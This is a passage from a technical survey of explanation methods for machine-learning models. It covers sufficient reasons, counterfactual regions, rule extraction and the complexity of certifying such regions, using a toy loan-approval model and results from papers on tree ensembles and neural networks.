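LORE doesn't need bins because fitting the tree determines where to divide each feature. But the tree only approximates the model, so the two can disagree. Suppose a tree for the toy lender refuses everyone with an income below 45 and savings below 8. An applicant with an income of 44.5 and savings of 7.9 satisfies this rule, but the model gives her a score of 60.3, which is enough to get the loan. Dandl and colleagues note that a tree often approximates the model poorly, and that a tree detailed enough to make every box perfectly precise would be overfitted.

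Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas (2022), in *Conclusive Local Interpretation Rules for Random Forests*, give an example of a faulty rule. A bank tells a customer who earns $2,200 a month that he qualifies for a loan because, among other things, he earns at least $1,000. His employer then temporarily cuts his pay to $1,700. When he applies for the loan, the bank refuses him, although $1,700 is well within the range it gave him.

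Their method, LionForests, avoids this by using the random forest itself. A forest consists of many trees that vote, and LionForests keeps enough of the paths that the query follows to determine the result. It then combines the ranges along those paths. In the paper's own tests, LionForests was more precise and faster than the methods it was compared with, but its rules were longer and had lower coverage. Greater precision probably lowers coverage because each condition that rules out an exception also rules out many inputs that would have received the same prediction.

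Mollas and colleagues call a rule conclusive if no change within its ranges, or to a feature it leaves out, alters the prediction. But their formal definition considers changes to only one feature at a time, so "income below 50 and savings below 10" would be conclusive for the toy applicant, even though the lender approves an income of 49 with savings of 9. The method seems to do better than the definition requires, because an input within all the combined ranges follows the same paths through those trees as the query and receives the same votes.

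### Sufficient reasons and their inflated versions

Researchers in formal explainability translate the model into logic and have a solver prove that a region contains no exceptions. This requires full access to the model. Their basic explanation is the sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation: a set of features X whose present values settle the prediction. For every input x,

if xᵢ = qᵢ for every feature i in X, then f(x) = f(q).

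X must also contain no unnecessary features. An anchor that fixes features to exact values has the same form, but a sufficient reason allows no exceptions.

Exact values make an explanation narrow. In *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023) point out that a height between 1.75 and 1.84 metres is more informative than a height of 1.825 metres. They therefore "inflate" the sufficient reason by replacing each value with as large a set of values as possible.

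In one of their examples, a student gets 5 out of 10 for a quiz, 10 for an exam, 5 for homework and 8 for an optional project. The final score is the higher of the project mark and a weighted average of the other three (30% quiz, 60% exam, 10% homework). The student scores 8, which earns a B (at least 7 but below 9). A sufficient reason for the B is "quiz 5 and project 8", because even full marks on the exam and homework would raise the average only to 8.5. The inflated version is "quiz from 0 to 6.6 and project from 7 to 8.8". The student learns that the project secured the B and that even a zero on the exam would not have lost the grade.

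The method also handles categorical features. If a model classifies a young adult with a red car as an accident risk, the inflated explanation might be "young adult or senior, with a red, blue, green or black car". Anchors and the original MAIRE can only keep the colour red or allow every colour.

To inflate an explanation, the program widens the features one at a time, each as far as the solver can prove that the prediction stays the same. The result depends on the order. For the toy applicant, widening income first gives "income below 50, savings up to 5", with a coverage of 12.5%. Widening savings first gives "income up to 40, savings below 10", with a coverage of 20%. Because the program widens the first feature as far as it can before moving to the second, it would never find the more balanced "income below 45, savings below 7.5".

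Izza and colleagues tested the method on random forests of 100 trees for 38 datasets, and it took 7.11 seconds on average to produce an explanation. Forests suit the method because their trees compare each feature with a limited number of thresholds. The forest treats all values between two neighbouring thresholds the same way, so the solver can work with a finite list of intervals.

### The most general explanation

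*Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2025) removes the dependence on order by searching for the inflated explanation with the highest coverage. In the paper's example, a model predicts a high risk of disease for anyone aged at least 60 who weighs at least 80 kilograms. For a 65-year-old who weighs 85 kilograms, the most general explanation is an age from 60 to 80 and a weight from 80 to 150 kilograms, where the upper limits are the highest values allowed. The explanation omits blood type because it has no effect on the prediction.

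The search uses two solvers. The first proposes the largest box it has not yet ruled out, and the second looks inside that box for an input with a different prediction. For the toy applicant, the first proposal would be the entire input space. The second solver might find the approved input with an income of 70 and savings of 5. Since its savings are the same as hers, the next box must keep income below 70 to exclude it. If the second solver next found an approved input with an income of 45 and savings of 10, the following box could exclude it by limiting either income or savings. When the second solver proves that the box contains no input with a different prediction, the box is valid. It is also the largest valid box, because the first solver has already ruled out every larger one.

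This is essentially the task that Dandl and colleagues set, except that the result is proved rather than checked on samples. Izza and colleagues compared these boxes with ordinary inflated explanations for random forests on 12 datasets. Average coverage at least doubled on six of them. The biggest improvement was on bupa, a liver-disease dataset, where it rose from 0.4% to 4.2%. On a dataset about cars, it rose only from 52% to 54%. The search took about 33 seconds on average with the fastest solver. On a wine dataset it took 196 seconds, compared with 0.27 seconds for an ordinary inflated explanation, and the best boxes covered only 3.5% of the input space.

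Izza and colleagues argue that if people get only one explanation, the most general one is the most likely to seem sensible to them. This is plausible for the disease example, but not for the toy applicant, because her largest box includes no income higher than her own. A lender that wanted to show her how far she was from a loan would do better to give her a smaller box or two boxes.

Coverage can also include combinations of inputs that no real person could have, so *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) takes known constraints on the inputs into account. Under these constraints, explanations that look different can cover exactly the same cases. For example, if all retired customers and no others draw a pension, "she is retired" and "she draws a pension" cover the same customers. The method groups such equivalent explanations and keeps one from each group.

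Proofs become difficult as models grow. Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2026) write in *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles* that logic-based methods for tree ensembles often fail to scale with the number and depth of the trees. They propose using rule ensembles instead, which have a simpler structure. This only helps organisations willing to choose a model partly for the sake of its explanations.

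One can also apply the same logic to a sample of the model's predictions. Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez (2025), in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations*, do this with black-box access and an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the number of features times the number of sampled inputs. But they call the resulting sufficient reasons optimistic, because the sample may miss an exception.

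In their example, inputs have four yes-or-no features, and the query has "yes" for all of them. A sample of seven inputs gives two sufficient reasons: "the first feature is yes" and "the second and fourth are yes". When the other nine possible inputs are added, the second reason still holds, but the first fails. The original seven inputs were not enough to tell which reason would hold for all sixteen.

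## How is a region found in which the prediction changes?

A region in which the prediction changes can't contain the query, so a method has to choose where to put the region as well as how large to make it. It can't start at the query and work outwards, as it could if the prediction had to stay the same throughout the region. For the toy lender, one valid region is "income at least 44 and savings at least 8". The lowest score in it is 44 + 16 = 60, so the lender approves everyone inside. The applicant, with an income of 40 and savings of 5, is outside.

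This table compares that box with three others. As before, changes in income are divided by 10 and changes in savings by 2 when calculating distance, and coverage is calculated for incomes from 0 to 100 and savings from 0 to 20, assuming every combination is equally common.

| Box | Distance from applicant | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Income at least 50, savings at least 5 | 1 | 37.5% |
| Income at least 44, savings at least 8 | 1.9 | 33.6% |
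| Income at least 60 | 2 | 40% |
| Income at least 40, savings at least 10 | 2.5 | 30% |

The applicant needs a raise of 20 thousand to enter the largest box, instead of 10 for the nearest, but she could then spend all her savings. The box that starts at 44 and 8 is worse than the first on both measures, but it would suit her best if she could get a raise of 5 and save another 3.

### Boxes that a forest already contains

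Finding such a region is easiest for tree ensembles, because these models already divide the input space into boxes. Each tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so the inputs that it sorts into the same final group, called a leaf, form a box.

Suppose another lender uses three small trees and approves a loan if at least two of them vote for it. The first tree approves incomes of at least 45, the second approves savings of at least 8, and the third approves incomes of at least 55. The first and third trees both approve any income of at least 55, so everyone in that box gets the loan, however the second tree votes. The first and second trees both approve anyone with an income of at least 45 and savings of at least 8, so everyone in that box gets the loan too. Neither box has exceptions, which follows from the trees' rules without testing sample inputs.

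Several of the researchers who developed the Explanation Sets framework with Fernández and colleagues had previously developed RF-OCSE, an early method for random forests. *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2024) compared RF-OCSE with three other rule-finding methods on nine datasets. RF-OCSE's boxes were the nearest to the query on most of the datasets, but they were often so small that they contained no test records, which leaves a person little more choice than a single point would.

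VanNostrand, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe *FACET*, a system that stores many regions in a searchable index. The tree ensemble is guaranteed to give the wanted prediction everywhere in each region. In a loan demonstration by VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, users compare options on a dashboard and work out a plan that suits them. FACET doesn't need a fixed balance between a region's nearness and its size, because applicants can search for a region they can reach.

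On eight datasets, FACET produced explanations of similar quality to earlier methods in about a tenth of the time, and a preliminary user study suggested that people understood its regions better than single points. Three reviewers later reran the experiments on their own computers and got nearly identical results (VanNostrand, Kanellis and colleagues, 2024, *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2024 Paper*). This is good evidence that the code does what the paper describes, but weaker evidence about larger models, because the main comparison they reproduced used forests of only ten trees and the reviewers ran the original researchers' script rather than designing their own tests.

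### A map of the nearest boxes

OCEAN, which Parmentier and Vidal introduced in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (2021), finds the nearest counterfactual exactly, in a few seconds for ensembles of hundreds of trees, but it has to solve a new optimisation problem for every query. The method in *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) does most of its computation once, before the first query.

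They first convert the forest into a single list of boxes that don't overlap, each with one prediction. For the lender with three trees, cutting the space at every threshold would give six boxes, but four are enough:

- income below 45 (refused)
- income from 45 to 55, savings below 8 (refused)
- income from 45 to 55, savings at least 8 (approved)
- income at least 55 (approved)

A counterfactual map assigns every possible query to the nearest box with the wanted prediction. The applicant is 2 away from the first approved box and 1.5 away from the second, so the map assigns her to the second, "income at least 55". The method then returns the nearest point in that box, an income of 55 with savings of 5.

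A real forest may produce very many boxes, and measuring the distance to each would be slow. Khouna and colleagues group neighbouring boxes inside larger ones, and those inside larger ones still. If a larger box is farther from the query than the best box found so far, nothing inside it can be nearer, so the search skips it. They prove that the result is always the nearest counterfactual. A person can also change how much each feature counts towards the distance, for example by making a change of job add much more to it, without rebuilding the map.

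This table shows how long the two exact methods took, in seconds, for forests of 100 trees.

| Dataset | OCEAN, 1,000 queries | Map, preparation | Map, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical (BC) | 1,143 | 557 | 45 |
| Reoffending (CP) | 619 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Credit (FI) | 1,273 | 0.9 | 18 |
| Medical (PD) | 42,983 | 467 | 32 |
| Seeds (SE) | 5,069 | 120 | 8.5 |

On these figures, the map saves time after about 500 queries on the first medical dataset and after 11 on the second. An approximate method called LIRE searches only the boxes that contain training data. Including preparation time, it was much faster than the map on the two medical datasets and the seeds data, but slower on the other two datasets. Its counterfactuals were on average 1.1 to 3.4 times as far away as necessary, depending on the dataset.

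With larger forests, listing the boxes takes most of the time. For 1,000 deeper trees on the first medical dataset, preparation took 6,633 seconds. Khouna and colleagues therefore tried stopping after a million boxes and leaving the rest of the space unresolved. If the nearest approved box is closer than any unresolved area, it is still the right answer. Otherwise, the right answer can be closer by at most the difference between the two distances. Stopping early cut preparation to 180 seconds, and every counterfactual in their tests was still provably the nearest.

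The method returns only a point. It could also report the box without extra computation, but the box might not be a good explanation. The conversion divides up the space without regard to who will read the result, so the nearest box may be a thin slice of a much larger approved area.

### A target with room for error

Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues, in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, fix the size of the region first and then look for the nearest place to put it. If q is the query, d the distance, f the model's output and τ the output needed for the wanted prediction, the task is to choose x so as to

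minimise d(x, q) subject to f(x + s) ≥ τ for every s with |sᵢ| ≤ ρ for all i.

Here s is an error in reaching the target, and ρ is the largest error allowed in each feature. The prediction has to change for every input within ρ of x, so x is the centre of a valid box.

Suppose the toy applicant may miss her target by up to 1 thousand in each feature. In the worst case, both her income and her savings fall short by that amount, and she loses 1 + 2 = 3 points. Her target, the centre of the box, therefore needs a score of 63. The nearest such point is an income of 53 with savings of 5. The box around it covers incomes from 52 to 54 and savings from 4 to 6, and its worst corner, an income of 52 with savings of 4, scores exactly 60.

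The condition covers infinitely many errors, so Maragno and colleagues build a short list of the ones that matter by alternating between two problems. The first is to find the nearest point where the prediction stays changed under every error on the list. The second is to find an error that would undo the change at that point and add it to the list. For the toy applicant, the list starts with only an error of zero, and the first point found is an income of 50 with savings of 5. Missing both targets by 1 gives a score of 57, which is too low, so they add that error to the list. The next point is an income of 53 with savings of 5. No allowed error undoes the change there, so the search ends.

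With a decision tree, this procedure can go on forever. Suppose a lender approves every income of at least 50 and refuses the rest, and the allowed error is again 1. The proposal should be 51. The tree gives the same output for 49 as for 49.99, so the second problem doesn't favour the larger error. It might first return an error of 0.25, which moves the proposal to 50.25, then one of 0.3125, which moves it to 50.3125. Maragno and colleagues use a version of this example to show that the proposals can keep approaching a point that still isn't safe, here about 50.33, without passing it. They replace the tree's output with a function that falls steadily the deeper an input lies inside a refused leaf, so the second problem returns the full error of 1 at once. They prove that the search ends after finitely many steps, up to a small tolerance, for trees, tree ensembles and neural networks built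 from ReLU units, a common type whose output never jumps.

The method was tested by searching for regions around 20 queries from each of three datasets. All features ran from 0 to 1 and the allowed error was 0.05, so each region spanned a tenth of every feature's range. This table shows how many of each dataset's 20 searches finished within 1,000 seconds.

| Model | Banknotes (4 features) | Diabetes (8 features) | Ionosphere (34 features) |
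|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, depth 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Random forest, 100 trees | 20 | 7 | 4 |
| Boosted ensemble, 100 trees | 16 | 0 | 3 |
| Neural network, 100 units | 20 | 20 | 10 |

For the boosted ensemble on the diabetes data, the points that the unfinished searches had reached could still withstand errors of 0.022 on average. With forests of ten trees, every search finished, taking 7 to 15 seconds on average.

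The guarantee holds everywhere inside the box but not outside it. If the toy applicant aims for an income of 53 but her errors are random, as in the earlier example, she will fail about 9% of the time because some errors will take her outside the box. The region also describes her options poorly. It covers 0.2% of the toy input space, compared with 37.5% for "income at least 50 and savings at least 5", and she could take its upper limits of 54 for income and 6 for savings to mean that earning or saving more would be a mistake.

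### Ranges that work with high probability

A region that may contain a few exceptions can be larger, and methods can find one for more kinds of models. Amoukou and Brunel (2022), in *Rethinking Counterfactual Explanations as Local and Regional Counterfactual Policies*, look for such a region in two steps. They first choose S, the smallest group of features for which the wanted prediction has a probability of at least π when the features in S vary as they do in the data and the others keep the query's values. They then choose a range for each feature in S, so that the ranges include as much of the data as possible while the probability of the wanted prediction inside them is at least π_C.

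With the toy applicant's savings at 5, the lender approves half of all incomes, so income alone is enough if π is 50%. If π_C is 95%, the largest range is "income at least 47.4", because only 5% of the incomes between 47.4 and 100 are below 50.

This rule is accurate but could still badly mislead her, because all the exceptions are at the lower end of the range, where she will be if she makes the smallest change that satisfies the rule. With an income of 48, her chance of a refusal is 100%, not 5%. A probability averaged over a range is informative for someone who could end up anywhere in it, but most people who need a loan will probably stop making changes soon after they reach the lower end.

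In practice, Amoukou and Brunel train a random forest to imitate the model and build the range from the forest's leaves. Each leaf must reach the required probability on its own, which should reduce the problem, although exceptions could still cluster on one side of a leaf. The method needs only the model's predictions because it works with the imitation. It also handles regression and can return several separate ranges.

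They used it on a model that predicts the median house price in Californian districts. For 1,566 districts with prices below $100,000, they looked for changes that would raise the prediction to between $200,000 and $250,000. They generated one altered input from each rule, and all reached the target. For one district with 703 rooms and 202 bedrooms, the rule required 2,132 to 3,546 rooms and 214 to 491 bedrooms, with everything else unchanged. The stated probability of success was 97%. But the district has 212 households, which would then average 10 to 17 rooms each, few of them bedrooms, so the rule may describe the model correctly without sensibly describing a richer district.

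Amoukou and Brunel compared their rules with AReS and CET, two methods that give the same advice to whole groups of people, on three classification datasets about diabetes, breast cancer and reoffending. Inputs generated from their rules received the wanted prediction in 90% to 100% of cases, compared with 34% to 100% for AReS and 21% to 100% for CET. A drawback on the breast-cancer data was that their rules changed seven to nine features, while AReS changed three or four.

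Amoukou and Brunel also added random errors to the altered inputs, and the prediction stayed the same 96% to 98% of the time. The smallest of these errors were as large as those that made roughly half of ordinary nearest-point counterfactuals fail in tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues. But Amoukou and Brunel had chosen the most typical input they could find within each range, not the one nearest the query, so their result gives little evidence about how stable the prediction is for people who change their inputs only enough to reach the edge of the range.

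### Rules prepared in advance for every query

T-CREx, the method that Bewley and colleagues propose, prepares a small set of rules for everyone and then looks up the right one for each query. It needs only black-box access and works as follows:

1. Train a decision tree, or a forest, to imitate the model. Every node of the tree must contain at least a set share of the data, such as 2%.
2. Treat each node as a candidate box. Keep the boxes in which at least a set share of the data, such as 90%, gets the wanted prediction, and drop any box that lies inside another.
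3. Extend the edges of the remaining boxes across the whole space, which divides it into cells. Everyone in a cell has to change the same features to reach a given box.
4. Find the best box for each cell, and merge neighbouring cells that have the same best box. Bewley and colleagues call the merged areas metarules.

T-CREx chooses the box that requires changes to the fewest features. If two boxes tie, it chooses the one that contains more of the data. It ignores how large the changes are. For example, if "income at least 50 and savings at least 5" and "income at least 60" were both candidates for the toy applicant, she would need to change only her income to reach either one. T-CREx would return the second because it contains more of the data, so she would aim for a raise twice as big as she needs.

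Bewley and colleagues leave out distance because it varies continuously. Two people in the same cell could therefore have different nearest boxes, and the method could no longer assign one box to each cell. The omission did surprisingly little harm in their tests. T-CREx's boxes were closer to the query than those of AReS and LORE on seven of the nine datasets, perhaps because a large box is likely to have an edge nearby.

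The benchmark also shows a trade-off between size and accuracy. With the threshold at 99%, T-CREx had the most accurate rules on eight of the nine datasets. At 90%, its rules were less accurate but contained more of the data than any other method's on all nine. Either version explained every test record in all nine datasets in less than five seconds in total, whereas AReS took about 13 times that long, on average, for each record in a single credit dataset. The thresholds apply to the data used to build the rules, so neither version guarantees that a new input in the box will get the wanted prediction.

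For census data on income, T-CREx produced two rules and five metarules. According to one rule, an unmarried 45-year-old without a degree who works 35 hours a week would probably get a prediction of high income if they were married and had a bachelor's degree. Their age would have to stay between 40 and 51, and their working week at 40 hours or less. At 55, the same person would fall under a different metarule and would also have to work at least 41 hours. The metarules show that the advice changes with age, which no explanation of the first query alone could show. The limits in a rule only mark where the tree happened to divide the data, so they don't imply that a 45-year-old who works longer hours will lose the prediction of high income, though a reader could easily conclude this.

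*Region-aware Minimal Counterfactual Rules for Model-agnostic Explainable Classification* (Gagliardi, Alfeo and colleagues, 2025) introduces RaMiCo, a method that builds rules from single-feature changes tested on the model. It takes two records with different predictions and copies one feature's value from the second record into the first. If this changes the prediction, RaMiCo stores the switch. It then averages all the switches that involve the same feature and the same two predictions. For example, switches in age from 30 to 35, 32 to 38 and 28 to 33 become a rule that raising age from about 30 to about 35 changes the prediction.

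The average of several stored switches may fail even when each switch works. Suppose the toy lender's data yield one switch from an income of 40 to 50 for someone with savings of 5, and another from 20 to 30 for someone with savings of 15. Both lead to a score of 60. The average switch is from 30 to 40, which doesn't help the toy applicant, who already has an income of 40 and has been refused.

To explain a single prediction, RaMiCo averages only the switches from similar records, which makes such mistakes less likely but still possible. Gagliardi and colleagues tested how often following each method's rules changed the prediction as described, using two models on each of five datasets. The average was 73.7% for RaMiCo, 61.3% for LORE and 70.2% for rules from an imitation tree. RaMiCo's rules were also the shortest, but they worked less than half the time on data about customers who leave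 a telephone company. A rule that fails for one person in four may still help an analyst see which features affect a model's predictions, but a lender should not give it to an applicant as advice.

### Many options for one person, or one change for many people

A set of alternatives for one query and a shared explanation for many queries may both take the form of a box, but they serve different needs. The toy applicant wants to know all the ways she could get a loan. The lender's auditor may want to know whether one change would help most of the people the lender refuses, or whether women have to change more than men.

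An explanation for a group can give its members the same change or the same destination. Suppose the lender has also refused a man with an income of 30 and savings of 10, whose score is 50, the same as the applicant's. A raise of 10 thousand would get each of them a loan, so they can share that change. If they instead share the destination "income at least 50 and savings at least 5", the man needs a raise of 20 thousand instead of 10. CET divides people into groups with a decision tree and gives each group one change. GLOBE-CE gives a group one direction of change, and each person moves as far in that direction as necessary.

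Amoukou and Brunel extend their rules to groups by letting the unchanged features lie anywhere in a range instead of fixing them at one person's values. These regional rules gave a change for 100% of the test records in the breast-cancer data, 100% in the reoffending data and 70% in the diabetes data, compared with 43%, 81% and 44%, respectively, for AReS.

In their illustration, two people who work 25 hours a week have been refused a loan. The second person earns $45,000, and the rule for that person alone requires 40 to 45 hours and a salary of $48,000 to $50,000. The rule for the group requires 35 to 45 hours and a salary of $40,000 to $50,000, so under it the second person would need only ten more hours and no raise. A group rule that is right about most people can still be wrong about this one, because its probability is an average over everybody it covers.

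Distributional counterfactuals go further and drop the requirement that each person's prediction should change. Gu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *DISCOVER*, give the example of a policy maker who wants to shift the distribution of risk in part of the population. Their method searches for an altered version of the whole group that makes this quantity small:

(1 − η) · Qₓ + η · Q_y

Qₓ measures how far the altered group is from the original one, and Q_y measures how far the model's predictions for it are from a target distribution. Both are based on the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far the values in one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. A weight η between 0 and 1 combines Qₓ and Q_y into a total. In each round, DISCOVER edits only the few records that contribute most to this total, tries several versions and keeps the best. It returns a result only if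 a statistical test confirms that both distances are within set limits. DISCOVER works with any model.

Gu and colleagues compared DISCOVER with four other methods on data about reoffending, home-equity credit and German loans. For tree-based models, DISCOVER's predictions were closest to the target on the reoffending and German data. On the home-equity data, GLOBE-CE came closer, with a distance of 0.11 against DISCOVER's 0.16, but it moved the inputs about 130 times as far. AReS hardly changed the inputs in any of these tests and left the predictions far from the target.

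DiCE explains each person separately, and its predictions were farther from the target than DISCOVER's in all three of these tests. This is expected because DiCE is designed to change everyone's prediction, while the target describes the group. However, if the target is for half of a refused group to get loans, a distributional counterfactual can meet it without changing anything for the other half, who then learn nothing about how to get a loan.

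## How hard is it to compute a region and to guarantee it?

Many of the searches for regions ran out of time or returned a box that could have been larger. Better software can help, but some of the problems are hard for any algorithm. Querying the model is also not enough to establish some guarantees.

### What "NP-hard" means

Suppose a lender uses 50 yes-or-no features, and a refused applicant wants to know the fewest changes that would get her the loan. Trying every combination would mean checking 2⁵⁰ of them, about a quadrillion, and each extra feature doubles the number. Computer scientists call a problem easy, or solvable in polynomial time, if some algorithm can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.

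Deciding whether some approved input differs from hers in at most three features is a problem in NP, the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that we can check quickly. Here the proof is the approved input itself, which we can check by running the model once. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, though nobody has proved it.

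Finding the nearest counterfactual for a tree ensemble is NP-hard. This implies that any algorithm will be slow on some models, but not necessarily on a particular lender's model. Khouna and colleagues, for example, needed only milliseconds per query once they had prepared their map.

### Results for single points

This table combines results from a literature survey by Artelt and colleagues, from Alfano and colleagues, and from *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020). Most of the results assume yes-or-no features. The last column covers regions. The smallest sufficient reason is the one that fixes the fewest features at the query's values.

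| Model | Nearest counterfactual | Farthest semifactual | Smallest sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Decision tree | Easy | Easy | NP-hard |
| Neural network (ReLU) | NP-hard | NP-hard | Probably harder than any problem in NP |
| Tree ensemble | NP-hard | No result listed | At least NP-hard |
| Nearest neighbours | NP-hard | No result listed | NP-hard |

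Linear models are easy because each change has a fixed effect on the score. In Alfano and colleagues' hiring example, everyone starts with 1 point. The model adds 2 for asking for less than $5,000 a month, subtracts 2 for wanting part-time work, and accepts anyone with at least 0. An applicant who asks for less than $5,000 and wants full-time, on-site work has 3 points. To find her farthest semifactual, one starts with the changes that lower her score least. Switching to remote work leaves her score at 3, and switching to part-time work lowers it to 1. Asking for more money would lower it by another 2, and she would be rejected, so she can change at most two features. In a neural network, the effect of one change can depend on all the others, so the changes have no such order.

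With a decision tree, one can check each leaf and count how many of the query's features would have to change to reach it. The result for nearest-neighbour classifiers depends on the distance measure. Finding the nearest counterfactual becomes easy if the features are continuous and the measure is straight-line distance.

For linear models, decision trees and neural networks, finding the farthest semifactual is no harder than finding the nearest counterfactual. Alfano and colleagues found no natural way to turn one problem into the other, so they proved the semifactual results separately.

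Artelt and colleagues prove that even finding an approximately optimal counterfactual can be hard. They use the loss of Wachter and colleagues, which adds the error in the prediction to a weighted distance. For neural networks, tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour models with yes-or-no features, no fast algorithm can guarantee a loss within even an exponentially large factor of the best possible, unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm.

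This is less discouraging for a lender than it seems. If distance is the number of features changed and there are 50 features, no counterfactual can be more than 50 times as far away as the nearest one. The exponential gap must therefore come mainly from failing to get the wanted prediction, and a lender that has approved anyone already knows an input that gets that prediction. The survey also cites an earlier result by Weng and colleagues on distance itself. For a ReLU network with n neurons, any fast algorithm will sometimes return a counterfactual roughly ln n times as far away as the nearest, which is about seven times as far with 1,000 neurons.

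Requiring plausibility can make an easy problem hard. If a neural network is used to determine which altered inputs are plausible, finding the nearest plausible counterfactual is NP-hard even for a linear model. Artelt and colleagues suggest that researchers should usually aim for a reasonably good explanation instead of the best one. They point out that some types of model may be unsuitable for applications that need the best one.

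### Is a region harder than a point?

Checking a region can be harder than checking a single counterfactual point. Checking a point takes one run of the model, while checking a box requires ruling out every exception inside it. Barceló and colleagues show that checking a sufficient reason is easy for linear models and decision trees but coNP-complete for neural networks. This means that a single exception is a quick disproof, but there is probably no equally quick way to confirm that there are none.

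For some models, finding the best region is also harder than finding a single point. With decision trees, counterfactual and semifactual points are both easy to find, but finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard. With neural networks, finding either kind of point is NP-hard, and finding the smallest sufficient reason would probably remain hard even if every problem in NP could be solved instantly. With linear models and yes-or-no features, all three are easy to find.

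Much of the difficulty comes from wanting the smallest reason. For a decision tree, one can start with every feature fixed, try freeing them one at a time, and leave a feature free if the prediction still cannot change. It is easy to find a reason this way, and it will contain no unnecessary features, though another reason might fix fewer. Artelt and colleagues' survey lists sufficient reasons for decision trees as easy to find, probably because it refers to reasons of this kind.

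*On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that allowing a region to contain a few exceptions makes the task harder for decision trees, where even a reason with no unnecessary features becomes hard to find. One difficulty is that fixing another feature can make a rule less accurate. Suppose a lender refuses everyone except people who have a job and no debts, and an applicant has both a job and debts. If all four combinations are equally common, the lender refuses 75% of people overall but only 50% of those with a job. A search that frees one feature at a time can therefore get stuck, even when freeing several together would work. The problem is easier for some restricted kinds of tree.

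Explanations are also harder to compute when they must cover enough of the reference cases that a person supplies. In *On the Computation of Example-Based Abductive Explanations for Random Forests*, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues (2024) prove that this requirement raises the problem to the same level of difficulty as finding the smallest sufficient reason for a neural network.

Given two sets of points, the maximum-box problem is to find the box of numeric ranges that contains as many of one set as possible and none of the other. With 100 points, there are about 100 places to put each side of the box. A box with two features has four sides, which gives about 100⁴, or 100 million, possibilities. With 20 features, there are about 100⁴⁰. In *The Maximum Box Problem and its Application to Data Analysis* (2002), Eckstein and colleagues describe the problem as solvable in polynomial time for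 any fixed number of features but NP-complete in general. Dandl and colleagues note that the same difficulty applies to their regional descriptors, which only add the condition that the box must contain the query.

The literature doesn't establish how regions and points compare in difficulty in general. Artelt and colleagues call continuous features largely unexplored, and Alfano, Greco and colleagues, in *Theoretical Basis and Computational Complexity of Semifactual Explanations*, leave non-binary features to future work. Less is known about regions in which the prediction changes. Amgoud and Cooper prove that when the model is a known logical formula, finding a counterfactual is NP-hard for all five of their types, including those that must hold for every input containing the new values. For one type, the proof requires features with more than two values. But for a tree ensemble, a counterfactual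 map gives a valid box along with the nearest point.

### What queries alone can certify

Suppose the lender has already chosen a box and tests it with 300 inputs drawn at random from inside it. If at least 1% of the box were exceptions, the probability that none of the 300 would be an exception is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So if all 300 receive the promised prediction, the lender can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than 1% of the box.

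Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, give the general formula for the number of inputs:

M = log(δ) / log(ρ), rounded up

Here ρ is the share of the box that must be right, and δ is the accepted risk of passing a box that falls short. With ρ at 99% and δ at 5%, M is 299 inputs. With δ unchanged, M rises to 2,995 for ρ at 99.9% and to about three million for a failure rate below one in a million. Showing that there are no exceptions would require ρ to be 1, and because the logarithm of 1 is 0, no finite number of inputs is enough.

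For example, the toy lender might tell its applicant that it refuses everyone with an income below 46 and savings below 8. This is false, because someone with an income of 45 and savings of 7.9 scores 60.8 and gets the loan. But the claim is wrong for only 0.27% of the region, so a test of 300 random inputs from it would find no exceptions 44% of the time. It would be correct to conclude that the failure rate is below 1%, but the applicant could still become an exception, because the exceptions are all in the corner of the region where both her income and her savings have risen.

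The guarantee also depends on how one draws the inputs. If they are spread evenly over the box, the guarantee applies to a share of the box's volume, and a corner with 1% of the volume could contain half of the lender's customers.

Testing more boxes also makes it more likely that one passes by chance. Out of 100 boxes that each have a failure rate of exactly 1%, about five would pass a test with 300 inputs, and a program that kept searching until a box passed would find one of them. Havasi and colleagues make each test stricter than the last, so that the chances of wrongly accepting a box add up to no more than δ over the whole search.

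Havasi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the number of queries needed to find the largest box grows at least as fast as the number of ways to choose half of the features. There are 252 ways for 10 features, 184,756 for 20 and about 155 million for 30. The proof uses a large family of models that agree almost everywhere but have different largest boxes, so each query can rule out at most one of them. Unlike a conclusion drawn from NP-hardness, this limit doesn't depend on the unproved assumption that P ≠ NP. The paper calls the task infeasible for 10 to 30 features, which seems too pessimistic at the lower end. At a millisecond per query, the 184,756 queries for 20 features take about three minutes, but the search would take some 4,000 years with 50 features.

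Choosing queries well helps, but doesn't remove the uncertainty. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) looks for the widest box, centred on the query, in which an explanation stays accurate. One strategy samples evenly, and an adaptive one concentrates on the places where the explanation is least accurate. In a test with 10 features, the correct box extended 0.1 in each direction. With only 10 queries, the adaptive strategy certified 0.142. With 10,000 queries, both strategies found 0.1, but a third still gave 0.117, which across 10 features makes the box nearly five times the correct volume.

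### Proofs that use the model's structure

Dhurandhar and colleagues show how to certify a region without querying the model, given a known limit on how fast its output can change. For example, the toy lender's score changes by at most 2.24 points for each thousand of straight-line distance. The applicant is 10 points short, so the lender refuses everyone within 10 / 2.24, or about 4.5 thousand, of her. The limit has to come from the model's weights or design, because no finite set of queries can establish it.

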